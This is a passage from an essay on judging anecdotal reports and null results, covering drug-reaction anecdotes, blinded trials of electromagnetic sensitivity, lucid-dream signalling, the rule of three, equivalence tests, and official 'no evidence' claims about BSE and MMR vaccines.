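Judging a strange story requires knowing how often such reports are false, just as judging ten published recoveries requires knowing how many treated patients did badly. The four views disagree largely because they assume different values for this false report rate. Hume expected false reports of marvels to be common, while Swinburne treats them as uncommon until shown otherwise. People who withhold belief often think that nobody knows the rate. Aronson and Hauben argue that good documentation can bring it close to zero in a particular case, such as when a patient's kidney stone is found to be made of the drug.

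Jokers and liars raise the rate of wrong reports, but honest people also report things that did not happen, or give the wrong cause for things that did. Some of these honest mistakes are regular enough for a rough estimate of how often they occur.

### How honest people come to be wrong

Suppose that a dream matches a later event by pure chance once in 10,000 nights. Someone dreams that a relative has died, for example, and the relative dies that week. The chance of getting through one night without a match is 0.9999, so the chance of at least one match in a year is:

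1 − 0.9999^365 = 3.6%

If a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance on any given night of a dream that happened to match a real event, about ten people in a town of 100,000 would have such a dream each night. About 3,600 would have at least one each year, and just over half the town would have one within twenty years. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but even at one in a million, about 36 people in the town would have a matching dream each year, and each could truthfully say that the odds against it that night were a million to one.

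How much weight a listener should give a dream that came true depends on how he heard about it. If a woman writes down one night's dream, hands him the note in the morning and the event follows, chance would have produced the match 1 time in 10,000, so the likelihood ratio could be as high as 10,000. If a newspaper asks its readers for dreams that came true, thousands of people in the town could write in even if nobody can foresee anything. One such letter has a likelihood ratio close to 1, although it may be just as accurate as the woman's note. A man whose 100 acquaintances tell him about every match should expect three or four stories a year by chance alone.

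People don't write to newspapers about dreams that matched no later event. De Vocht and Röösli point out in *Electrohypersensitivity* (2025), a review of illnesses that people blame on electrical devices, that every anecdote that reaches the public has gone through some selection of this kind.

People who treat a symptom on its worst day also tend to credit the treatment with improvement that would have happened anyway. Imagine a man whose back pain varies from 1 to 6 each day, as randomly as the roll of a die, and who uses an ointment only when it reaches 6. His pain will be milder the next day five times in six, even if the ointment does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If he had used the ointment only when his pain was at 2, it would have been worse the next day four times in six, and he might have thought the ointment was harmful. Real pain changes more slowly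 because it carries over from one day to the next, but as long as it has a usual level, more ordinary days will tend to follow an unusually bad one.

Expecting to feel ill can make a person feel ill, which doctors call the nocebo effect. De Vocht and Röösli describe experiments in which volunteers reported symptoms after researchers falsely told them that an electromagnetic field was on. A volunteer who got a headache this way would be right that she had one and that it began after the announcement, but wrong to blame the field.

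People also revise their memories without noticing. A week after an aunt's death, someone can remember a dream about an old woman in a hospital bed as a dream about the aunt. If such revision makes apparent matches ten times as common, about 31% of people will remember a prophetic dream each year instead of 3.6%, without lying. A note written before the event guards against this, which is one reason the woman who hands over her note in the morning deserves more attention than someone who recalls a dream at the funeral.

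### Forty-seven reports, eighteen years later

These calculations show how false reports can arise, but not how many reports are false. For most kinds of strange experience, nobody has counted the false reports. Drug reactions are an exception, because doctors publish suspected reactions in journals and other people can later check whether further evidence supported them.

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, checked whether first reports of drug reactions in four leading British and American medical journals were later confirmed. Venning chose reports from 1963 because Britain's national reporting scheme for drug reactions started in 1964, and because other researchers had since had 18 years to confirm them. The journals contained 52 reports that seemed to be the first warning of a reaction. Five came from deliberate studies, and the other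 47 were anecdotes, many describing a single patient.

Venning first looked for reasons to believe each anecdote when it appeared, and found good ones for 28 of them.

| Reason to believe the report in 1963 | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reaction was immediate | 5 | Collapse after a local anaesthetic |
| It occurred where the drug was applied | 4 | Skin losing its colour after hydrocortisone |
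| Doctors already knew it from another form or brand of the drug | 5 | Bleeding from an aspirin sold as safe for the stomach |
| It came back on rechallenge | 5 | Short sight after the antibiotic tetracycline |
| It fitted what doctors knew about the drug or its relatives | 8 | Bowel stoppage after the antidepressant amitriptyline |
| A very rare event happened repeatedly | 1 | Five cases of a rare syndrome after degraded tetracycline |
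| None of these | 19 | Heart attack in a woman taking the contraceptive pill |

Venning then searched textbooks, two computer databases and the health department's own files for evidence on the remaining 19 reports. Over 18 years, researchers had satisfactorily confirmed seven of them but not the other 12. Together with the earlier 28, that makes 35 clearly correct reports out of 47, or 74%.

The 74% mixes two very different groups. Among the 19 reports with nothing special to recommend them, 7 (37%) proved correct, so at worst nearly two-thirds were false alarms. Venning noted that there was "no absolute proof of any false positives" among the reports overall, which could be a reason to trust them, but thought no regulator could sensibly act on this weaker group without further checks.

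The table is weaker evidence for its list of features than it may appear. The 28 reports count as correct because Venning found their contents convincing, and only the other 19 were tested against 18 years of later research. Venning called the study preliminary and wanted someone to follow a larger set of reports, perhaps from 1964 to 1966, to see whether the features predict confirmation. They probably do, because each makes a coincidence less likely or raises the prior probability. Venning also suggested looking at dose, because harm that appears mainly at the highest doses is less likely to be a false alarm.

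Confirming the true reports took time. Researchers needed seven years to verify that the pill could cause heart attacks, and the medical profession did not generally accept it until controlled studies appeared in 1976, 13 years after the first report. A doctor who read that first report would have been wrong to dismiss it as a coincidence, but withholding belief would have meant waiting all 13 years for an answer.

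Of the 12 unconfirmed reports, eight concerned rare conditions, seven of them blood disorders. For these, Venning found no further published cases in 18 years, although the health department had received a few unverified reports about amitriptyline. The original patients may have fallen ill by coincidence, or they may have had a real drug reaction so rare that nobody published another case. The other four reports concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women on the pill and miscarriage after an injection of antibodies. More anecdotes about hair loss appeared, but Venning did not count them as confirmation.

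Repeated reports are weaker evidence when chance alone would produce many such cases. Suppose that one woman in 200 notices unusual hair loss in any year. Among a million women on the pill, 5,000 would notice it by coincidence each year, so three published cases, or even thirty, are next to no evidence that the pill is responsible. Now suppose that one person in a million develops a rare syndrome in any year, and that 10,000 people took degraded tetracycline. Chance would produce about one case in a century, so the five cases that doctors saw would be strong evidence against coincidence. Those five cases are real, but the other figures are hypothetical.

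Venning's later paper on the same subject, *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (1983), traced the discovery of 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alerts were almost always anecdotal reports. This is a good reason to publish and read anecdotes, but it does not show that most of them are right, because the paper started from proven reactions and so left out false alarms.

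All 47 reports also came from doctors who had examined a patient and persuaded an editor to print the case. Venning's figures therefore don't apply to the stories people tell each other about remedies, dreams or lights in the sky, which could be wrong far more often.

### Reports that nobody followed up

Later surveys of drug reports suggest that many suspected reactions go years without detailed evaluation, a problem that Venning's count partly hides. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) cites a 2006 survey by Loke and others of 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals had described in 1997. Almost six years after those reports appeared, nobody had evaluated 52 of the reactions in detail, and controlled studies supported only three.

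Nobody followed up 52 of the 63 reports, so the survey gives no grounds for saying how many of those were right, and 3 in 63 should not be read as a 5% success rate. Controlled studies supported 3 of the 11 reports that were examined, but researchers may have chosen those 11 because they looked unusually plausible or worrying.

Publishers of drug reference books added some of the suspected reactions without waiting for further studies. By the time of the survey, the compendium of British manufacturers' product information had added 15, and the prescribing handbook that British doctors use had added seven. In each book, only one of the added reactions had support from later studies. A patient could easily have taken the others for established facts.

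In the 2024 study, Loke and colleagues looked at a newer source of suspicions, the reports of possible drug reactions that patients, doctors and pharmacists send to national databases. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects these reports from 150 countries. Researchers search them for reactions that turn up unusually often with a particular drug, a method known as disproportionality analysis. For instance, if 4% of the reports about one drug mention ringing in the ears, compared with 1% of the reports about other drugs, the researchers publish a "signal".

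The method uses thousands of anecdotes at once, but it has the same weaknesses as a single one. Nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble. Those who took it may also differ from other patients in ways the database does not record, including the disease they took it for. Because the data are free and an online calculator takes seconds, one person can run hundreds of comparisons. If someone runs 200 comparisons on drugs that do nothing unusual, about ten should look significant at Fisher's 5% level.

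Loke and colleagues found 56 newly suspected reactions to 24 drugs in papers from 2017 to 2021. The typical paper had seven citations, but none of the citing papers had tested the suspected reaction. A separate search found no study confirming any of the 56. One of them was miscarriage after antiviral drugs, and a later cohort study had found no link between those drugs and bad pregnancy outcomes.

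The score of 0 in 56 is weak evidence against these reports because Loke and colleagues could find only one that researchers had tested. Some follow-up studies may still be under way, since the search took place in June 2023, two to six years after the papers came out.

Two groups have tested the reliability of such signals against better evidence, with different results. One group picked drugs at random and, for 125 possible side effects, found only a weak match between the database signals and reviews of controlled trials. The other started with 15 reactions established well enough that European regulators had acted on them, and found that the signals matched studies of patients fairly well. Loke and colleagues point out that the second group had chosen cases it already knew to be important. The signals may therefore be a fair guide to the size of a real harm but a poor guide to whether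 a new suspicion is real.

Following up on a report does not always take much work. *Unknown adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reports in a hospital setting* describes a hospital that kept track of patients with previously unknown reactions after the first report. Doctors had further test results for more than 80% of the suspected drug-reaction pairs, and the new information helped strengthen or discard the link in almost one in four. Many of these results were still pending when the patient went home.

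### Whether anyone can feel a phone signal

The woman who blamed a phone mast for the hum in her bedroom agreed that her neighbour's test, switching the mast off on nights she wasn't told about, would be fair. Researchers have run similar tests for decades with people who believe that electromagnetic fields make them ill and who commonly report headaches, poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating. In surveys, the share of people who call themselves sensitive to these fields has ranged from 1.5% in Sweden in 1997 to 13% in Taiwan in 2007, so millions of people have sincerely made this claim.

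For *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms* (2007), Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues built an imitation phone mast in a shielded room at the University of Essex. Volunteers sat five metres from an antenna hidden behind a screen. The antenna gave out a 2G phone signal, a 3G signal or nothing. The volunteers and experimenters knew which in the first test, but not in the later, double-blind tests. The table gives the median number of symptoms that the self-described sensitive volunteers reported.

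| | No signal | 2G signal | 3G signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knew what was on | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody knew what was on | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |

In the first row, the volunteers reacted when they believed the signal was on, so the laboratory was not too artificial, nor the questionnaire too crude, to pick up a reaction. In the second row, the difference disappears.

The volunteers also guessed whether a signal was present. In five-minute tests, the sensitive group answered "on" 66% of the time when it was on and 67% when it was off. In 50-minute tests the figures were 69% and 59%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Two of the 44 sensitive people who finished got all six guesses right, as did five of the 115 in the comparison group, almost the same proportion. Someone tossing a coin would do this one time in 64, and someone who worked out that two in every three signals were real would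 do better.

Twelve of the trial's 56 sensitive volunteers left after the first session, and the researchers recruited fewer people than planned. Sensitive volunteers also felt more agitated under the 3G signal even when blinded. But nearly half of them happened to get that signal in their first long blinded session, when they were most nervous, and the difference was no longer significant when Eltiti and colleagues compared people within the same session.

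An earlier trial at King's College London showed the same thing more clearly. *Are some people sensitive to mobile phone signals?* (2006) describes 60 people who said they often got headaches within 20 minutes of using a mobile phone. 60% of them believed the signal was on when it was, and 63% believed it was on when it was off. A volunteer's report of feeling a signal therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, so it was no evidence that the signal was on. The volunteers' headaches were real, though, and got worse during the 50-minute sessions and eased afterwards. Some volunteers had severe symptoms even when the signal was off.

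A few trials have seemed to support people who say they are sensitive to electromagnetic fields, as one would expect by chance among so many. *Electromagnetic hypersensitivity* (2005) reviewed 31 experiments with 725 such people and found some support in seven. Two of the seven research groups could not repeat their own results, three of the results appeared to be statistical artefacts, and the other two contradicted each other. *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields (formerly 'electromagnetic hypersensitivity')* (2010) brought the total to 46 blinded experiments with 1,175 people and still found no robust evidence that the fields trigger symptoms.

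The WHO commissioned the most recent full review, which appeared in 2024. According to BfS's *Spotlight on "The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields exposure"* (2024), a commentary from Germany's radiation protection office, the reviewers screened 8,908 publications and kept 40 studies. They made ten comparisons of headaches, sleep problems and general symptoms, some in sensitive people and some in the general population. None showed a significant effect, and every difference was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Symptoms were worse with the field on in six comparisons and milder in four. Sensitive people detected the field no better than anyone else, and both groups did about as well as guessing.

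An average can hide a few exceptional people, as BfS notes. Suppose that three of the 60 people in the London trial had been able to feel the signal, and that the other 57 said "on" 60% of the time whether or not it was on. The group would have said "on" 62% of the time with the signal and 57% without it, a gap too small to detect with 60 people. Some researchers have therefore tested individuals. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation agency, describes a trial in which 42 sufferers first tried out various fields and picked the type and strength to which they reacted. De Vocht and Röösli report that individual tests have so far identified nobody who is sensitive, and that running the trials in people's own homes, to reduce the pressure on participants, made no difference.

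Critics object that the tests depend on what patients say they feel. *The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* argues for biological tests instead and suggests that stray fields in the laboratory may have spoiled some of the comparisons. Stray fields could blur the difference between "on" and "off", but they do not easily explain why the Essex volunteers, in a shielded room, reported more symptoms only when they knew about the signal. The objection that harm may build up over years is stronger, since an hour-long experiment cannot detect such harm. Studies of long-term exposure have found no sign of it either, although de Vocht and Röösli rate that evidence as less certain.

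De Vocht and Röösli accept that no experiment can prove that nobody is sensitive to electromagnetic fields. But most sufferers claim to react within minutes to ordinary signals, and the blinded trials are good grounds for disbelieving that claim, though not for doubting that the sufferers are ill. De Vocht and Röösli think the most likely explanation for many of them may be that people with an existing complaint look for a cause and settle on electromagnetic fields. In that case, thousands of matching reports are little more evidence than one, because everyone has taken the same explanation from the same newspapers and websites.

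### Signals from inside a dream

In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that she is dreaming. The Dutch psychiatrist Frederik van Eeden coined the term in 1913 and described being fully aware while soundly asleep. According to *Lucid Dreaming* (Blackmore, 1991), many psychologists denied for more than 50 years that this was possible. Sleep researchers thought that the dreamers must have woken for a moment, or been drifting between sleep and waking, and mistaken this for a dream.

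Asking people in the morning could not settle the matter, because a dreamer who was right and one who was honestly mistaken would give the same account. A dreamer also can't call out, since most muscles are paralysed during REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the stage in which ordinary dreams usually occur, but the eyes still move.

Alan Worsley had had lucid dreams since childhood and had experimented with them in his teens. In *Alan Worsley's Work on Lucid Dreaming (1982)*, he recalls persuading Keith Hearne, a Hull University researcher with access to a machine for recording brain waves, to test him. They agreed that Worsley would move his eyes left and right eight times as soon as he knew he was dreaming. At 8:07 a.m. on 12 April 1975, the signal appeared on the recording in the middle of REM sleep.

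In one study, Hearne monitored 45 nights to record eight lucid dreams. In *Keith Hearne's Work on Lucid Dreaming*, Hearne (1991) reports that he asked other people to fake the signals and they failed. This reduces the false report rate for the recording, which would otherwise include anyone who lay awake and moved his eyes. Hearne also compared what dreamers signalled during the dream with what they described after waking, and the two agreed closely. Until then, he says, nobody had been certain how far to trust anyone's memory of a dream.

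Stephen LaBerge, at Stanford University, succeeded with the same method without knowing of Hearne's results. *Science* and *Nature* both rejected his first paper in 1980. Once the signals were accepted, researchers could use them to run experiments during dreams. LaBerge asked dreamers to signal, count off ten seconds and signal again. The count took 13 seconds on average, the same as when they were awake.

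More recently, experimenters have held simple conversations with sleepers. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* reports work by four research groups whose volunteers practised the method beforehand but did not know which questions they would be asked. One volunteer, a 19-year-old American who had had only two lucid dreams in his life, signalled during an afternoon nap that he was dreaming. A voice asked him for 8 minus 6, and he answered by moving his eyes within three seconds. Because he did not know the question in advance, his answer could not have been a habit continuing in sleep, as a prearranged signal conceivably might be.

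Before anyone tested their claims, lucid dreamers and people who said phone signals made them ill were both large, sincere groups that most scientists doubted. Lucid dreamers were describing their own state of mind, which a person is unusually well placed to judge, and their critics disputed only whether they had been asleep at the time. The people who blamed phone signals were also right about how they felt, but like the woman with the herbal capsule, they added a claim about the cause, and the blinded trials counted against it.

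Proof that lucid dreams occur does not make every report of one true. Blackmore notes that about half of people in surveys say they have had a lucid dream, and warns that those who never have can easily misunderstand the question. A sleep laboratory can check individual cases. In *How sleeping minds decide*, sleepers signalled by frowning and then smiling, and the signals agreed strongly with what they said on waking. *Combining Wake-Up-Back-to-Bed with Cognitive Induction Techniques* describes experiments in which seven of 50 volunteers reported a lucid dream. Independent judges who read their accounts classed all seven as lucid, but only five of the volunteers had made the agreed eye movements. The other two may have forgotten to signal, or may have only dreamed that they signalled.

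## When a lack of evidence counts against a claim

In decades of blinded trials, researchers have found nobody who can feel a phone signal. Nobody had looked in detail at 52 of the 63 drug reactions in Loke's survey. A sceptic could say there is no evidence for either claim, but this should count much more heavily against the first because its detection probability is higher. The detection probability is the chance that the search made so far would have found the effect if it existed.

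### What a failed search does to the odds

A woman tells her husband that there is a mouse in the kitchen. He starts with even odds that she is right, then looks for the mouse and finds nothing.

If there is a mouse, he will miss it with probability 1 − d, where d is the detection probability. If there is no mouse, he will find nothing unless he raises a false alarm, for instance by mistaking a caraway seed for a dropping. Let a be the probability of a false alarm. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is then:

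(1 − d) ÷ (1 − a)

If false alarms are so rare that a is close to zero, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and drops out:

odds after a failed search = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that a mouse is in his kitchen. He sets traps all over the kitchen for a week, and these would catch a mouse 95% of the time. If they stay empty, he should multiply the odds of a mouse by 0.05, which changes them from even to 1 to 20 and lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%. If he only glances in at noon, he may have a 10% chance of seeing a mouse that is there. Seeing none multiplies the odds by 0.9, so the probability falls only to about 47%.

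The starting odds still matter after a good search. If he had seen the mouse run under the fridge, he might have begun at 99 to 1 in favour of there being a mouse. After a week of empty traps, he should still be at about 5 to 1 in favour, and suspect that the traps had missed it.

False alarms are not always negligible. In one version of Fisher's tea test, a taster who names three cups in four correctly passes 37% of the time, and a guesser passes 3.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for failing is 0.63 ÷ 0.965, or about 0.66, so a failure cuts the odds that the taster has this ability by about a third. Fisher's method could not measure this reduction, as Jeffreys complained.

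A failed search for evidence counts against a claim when the search was more likely to succeed if the claim were true than if it were false. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly true only when this condition isn't met, usually because nobody has searched. Seeing no mice in a quick glance round the door is only slight evidence that a room has none, while a week of empty traps is much stronger evidence. Someone who would have counted a successful search as support for a claim must also count a failed one against it, though perhaps only slightly.

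Weak searches can add up. If 29 independent searches each have a 10% chance of detecting a real mouse, they will all miss it only 4.7% of the time, so together they provide about as much evidence as the week of traps. They provide much less if everyone looks in the same cupboard, because the searches are then no longer independent.

The detection probability also depends on exactly what someone claims. The blinded trials of phone signals had a good chance of detecting a reaction that occurs within minutes, but almost no chance of detecting harm that takes twenty years to appear. If a sufferer switches to claiming slow harm, the trials' null results still count against the quick reaction, and the new claim needs its own evidence.

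### No cases in 300 patients

The doctor whose patient tasted metal assumed that the problem would have come up in the trials. But if the tablet's trial had 300 patients and none of them reported the taste, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If nobody in a group of n people has a reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n.

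The rule comes from the chance of seeing no cases. If each patient has a probability p of the reaction, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so any rate above 3 in n would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

| Patients, none with the reaction | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one case if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
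|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 3% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% |

With 300 patients, the doctor can be fairly sure that the tablet does not give a metallic taste to as many as one patient in 50, but she can say very little about whether it affects one in 1,000.

The rule assumes that researchers would have recorded every case. If only one patient in ten with a metallic taste would have mentioned it, the trial in effect had only 30 people, and a rate of 1 in 10 is still possible. The rule also works only for events that hardly ever happen without the drug. Hair loss and headaches happen anyway, so to find out whether a drug causes them, researchers have to compare the rates with and without the drug.

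### Not significant, and no effect

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026) that a comparison can fail to show a difference for two reasons. There may be no difference worth caring about, or the researchers may have missed one because they had too few subjects or the data varied too much.

A trial of the herbal capsule might give 50 people the herb and 50 a placebo. If the herb works as well as paracetamol, so that 59% recover within two hours instead of 49%, the trial has only about a 17% chance of a significant result. Allowing for false alarms, a non-significant result would multiply the odds that the herb is this good by about 0.87. That is only weak evidence against the herb, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the herb does nothing.

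Tomek and colleagues recommend an equivalence test. The researcher first decides what difference would be too small to matter, which for the herb might be anything under 5 percentage points. She then tests two hypotheses, that the herb is better than the dummy by at least 5 points and that it is worse by at least 5. If she can reject both, she may conclude that any difference is smaller than 5 points. Running each test at the 5% level is equivalent to calculating a 90% confidence interval, a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, and checking that all of it lies between −5 and +5.

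Three imaginary trials show how the two kinds of test can come apart.

| People in each group | Better on herb | Better on dummy | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Significant difference? | Too small to matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 50% | −8 to +24 | No | Not shown |
| 2,500 | 51% | 50% | −1.3 to +3.3 | No | Yes |
| 50,000 | 51% | 50% | +0.5 to +1.5 | Yes | Yes |

A newspaper would report both of the first two trials as finding "no significant difference", but only the second gives a patient reason to skip the treatment. The third found a real difference that she would never notice.

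Equivalence tests have weaknesses too. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can make almost any effect "too small to matter", so she needs to set it beforehand and justify it. The test also concerns the average effect, so a herb that completely cured 1 person in 100 and did nothing for the others would raise the average by at most a point and pass as negligible.

Many researchers skip this step. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals, published in 2009, 2015 and 2021, that discussed a non-significant result of their own. They estimate that researchers treated the result as showing no effect in 76% to 85% of such articles, and raised the possibility that they had missed a real effect in only 4% to 8%. None of the 599 articles included the smallest effect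 the researchers would have cared about, which is the first thing an equivalence test requires.

Murphy and colleagues defined the error strictly, counting even articles that called two groups "similar". When an article discussed several non-significant results, they usually picked the most revealing sentence. Earlier surveys, some of which did not count such softer wording, found the error in 38% to 72% of articles. Murphy and colleagues found no significant change between 2009 and 2021, but by their own argument this does not show that the rate stayed the same.

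They also hold that a true effect nearly always exists, however small. That is plausible for a comparison between men and women, who probably differ a little on almost any questionnaire, but less so for the claim that a person can feel a phone signal, where the true effect could well be exactly zero. No finite study can distinguish a zero effect from a very small one, so data can show at most that an effect is too small to matter.

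The problem extends beyond psychology. According to a University of Oxford statement about Tomek's paper, about half of research papers and conference talks contain the error. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, re-examined the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics journals. Depending on the method, 37% to 63% of the estimates failed an equivalence test against standard benchmarks for a small effect, so the data did not show that those claims were true, though they may be.

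### Two meanings of "no evidence"

Newspapers and officials use the phrase "no evidence" with the same ambiguity. In *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguishes two meanings. Sometimes the phrase means that a claim is plausible, and even likely, but nobody has checked it, as with several early statements about COVID-19. Other times it means that researchers have checked the claim thoroughly and found it false. Readers who have seen claims of the first kind turn out to be true have little reason to be reassured when officials use the phrase for the second kind.

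Alexander mentions a joke paper in a medical journal that found no trials showing that parachutes help people who jump out of planes. Similarly, nobody has published an article on whether Henry VIII had a spleen. Both claims are still obviously true, because other knowledge makes their prior probability close to 100%. An empty literature doesn't change a claim's probability, which may already be very high or very low.

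He suggests that journalists write "no evidence either way" when nobody has investigated a remedy, and "scientists say it doesn't work" when that is what scientists think. The second wording sounds less authoritative, but it shows readers whose judgment they are relying on. It still omits how thoroughly anyone tested the remedy. "Three trials with 4,000 patients found no benefit" is only slightly longer and lets readers judge how likely the trials were to detect a benefit if there was one.

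Ordinary readers seem to be better at judging when a lack of evidence counts against a claim than the people who write "no evidence" statements assume. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, gave 879 British adults short passages that ended with someone declaring that there was no evidence of a danger, or something similar. In some passages, researchers had gathered nearly all the evidence one could hope for, and in others too little time had passed or too few studies existed. The passages also varied in whether the person making the statement had searched the available evidence thoroughly or hardly at all. In one, an asthma drug had gone through large trials in North America and Europe, and an expert committee had examined all the results. Participants then had to say whether the drug was safe.

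| Evidence gathered so far | Search of that evidence | Accepted the conclusion, invented case | Accepted the conclusion, real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete | Thorough | 68.4% (asthma drug) | 71.4% (scrapie in sheep) |
| Nearly complete | Limited | 33% (food additive) | 17.6% (genetically modified food) |
| Incomplete | Thorough | 16.6% (food poisoning) | 25.3% (swine flu vaccine) |
| Incomplete | Limited | 10.3% (factory chemicals) | 20% (BSE) |

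In the invented cases, acceptance fell from 68.4% when both conditions held to 10.3% when neither did. The real cases follow the same pattern less closely, probably because people already had opinions about genetically modified food. Each combination also had a different subject, so some of the variation may come from the subject rather than the quality of the search.

Cummings thinks participants gave too much weight to flaws in the evidence. One flaw seemed to make them harder to satisfy about everything else, which she attributes partly to the difficulty of reasoning with double negatives. The rule for failed searches gives another explanation. A search succeeds only if the effect has left some trace by now and the searcher finds it, so the chance of detection is the product of the two probabilities. If each is 95%, the product is about 90%. If one falls to 10%, the product is at most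 10%. People who rejected a conclusion because of one serious flaw were therefore reasoning well.

Nearly a third of participants would not call the asthma drug safe even after the thorough search, and they may also have been right. The passage mentions several thousand people in the trials. By the rule of three, a harm that never appeared among 3,000 people could still affect as many as 1 in 1,000.

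### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, was a real case of incomplete evidence and a limited search. This fatal brain disease appeared in British cattle in November 1986, and people feared that eating beef might give them something like Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a similar human illness.

In May 1990 a cat was found to have a disease of the same type, and the government's scientific advisers held an emergency meeting and reported that there was "no scientific justification for not eating British beef". In January 1994 Kenneth Calman, the government's Chief Medical Officer, responded to press reports about a sick 15-year-old girl by announcing that there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused CJD. In March 1996 ministers told Parliament that the disease had spread to humans.

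Cummings accepts that the statements were accurate for years. They misled people because of the incubation period. Diseases of this kind can take decades to show themselves, so a person who caught one from a hamburger in 1987 would probably still have seemed healthy in 1994. To see how little the absence of cases meant, suppose that 200 people had caught BSE by then, and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling ill so soon. The chance of even one case would be about 18%. Seeing none should have multiplied the odds that BSE could infect people by 0.82, which is hardly reassuring. (These figures are invented, and doctors would also have had to distinguish the case from ordinary CJD.)

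The sick cat also deserved some weight. If it had caught the disease from beef, then BSE could cross between species, which made human infection more probable.

Calman was more careful in October 1995. He repeated that there was currently no scientific evidence of a link, but added that doctors would have to keep watching for cases for some years because CJD has a long incubation period. Cummings found such qualifications rare during the epidemic. The official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government's communication about the risk had been flawed.

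The same wording was much better supported for scrapie, a related disease of sheep. In 1987, researchers who had followed CJD in France for 15 years and reviewed the literature from the rest of the world found no sign that people caught it from sheep. People had been eating sheep for long enough to fall ill if scrapie could infect them, and doctors had been looking for cases. Cummings treats this as proof that scrapie does not infect humans. The reasoning is sound, but it would be safer to say that scrapie very probably does not infect humans.

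British scientists then relied too heavily on this result. They argued that BSE would not infect people because it resembled scrapie, which does not. The search had been good, but it had covered only scrapie.

### Vaccines and autism

The claim that vaccines cause autism also began with a few people's reports, but researchers tested it in very large studies. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield described 12 children in *The Lancet*. According to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*, the parents of eight said their child had developed autism after the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The journalist Brian Deer later showed that a lawyer suing vaccine makers had paid Wakefield, and that Wakefield had concealed how selectively he chose the children. The journal retracted the paper in 2010.

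Even an honest report of those eight children would have been very weak evidence. There was no proper comparison with unvaccinated children, and, as *Vaccine Safety* explains, signs of autism tend to appear at about the age children receive the MMR vaccine. Suppose 600,000 children in a country get the vaccine each year, 1 in 100 of them is autistic, and the parents of 1 in 20 of those autistic children first notice signs in the month after the injection. About 300 families a year would then see signs of autism soon after the vaccine by coincidence, so someone looking for eight such cases could find them.

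In 1998 nobody had looked carefully for a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and a parent who withheld belief had a reasonable case. Researchers have since looked, and in the strongest single study, *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), the Danish epidemiologist Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010. They compared how quickly vaccinated and unvaccinated children were diagnosed with autism, allowing for differences such as having an autistic sibling.

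The hazard ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups received diagnoses at the same rate. Vaccinated children therefore had a rate 7% lower, and the data fit anything from 15% lower to 2% higher. The difference is not significant because the interval includes 1, but the interval is very narrow. We can calculate from its width how likely a study this precise would be to detect real effects of various sizes, if random error were the only problem.

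| If the vaccine really raised the risk of autism by | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 97.5% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |

By the rule for failed searches, the study is strong evidence against an increase in risk of 20% or more, but almost no evidence against an increase of 2%. The estimate of 0.93 adds to the evidence against an increase because it is on the side of lower risk. That result is about 200 times as probable if the vaccine has no effect as if it raises the risk by 10%.

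Besides random error, another problem is that families who refuse a vaccine may differ from other families in ways that no registry records. But other studies agree. *Further Evidence of MMR Vaccine Safety* (2019), a commentary on the Danish study, cites a combined analysis of earlier cohorts, with 1,256,407 children, and some smaller studies. The analysis gave an odds ratio (a similar measure) of 0.84, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.01. In 2026 Technology Networks reported that a study of the health records of 2.5 million American children also found no link.

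### "Have not ruled out"

Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that studies had shown no connection between vaccines and autism, according to Axios (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then personally instructed the agency to rewrite the page. In the new version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC calls "vaccines do not cause autism" a claim not based on evidence, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

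The CDC justifies the update by arguing that its earlier claim was unsupported and so broke the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. It adds that health agencies had made the claim to prevent vaccine hesitancy. A spokesman for Kennedy's department told Axios that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

Studies have not completely ruled out a link, but no null result can. A study of a finite number of people always leaves a confidence interval with some width, and a small enough effect could fall within it. In the same sense, studies have not ruled out that bananas cause autism. If agencies could deny only the links that studies had completely excluded, they could never call anything harmless.

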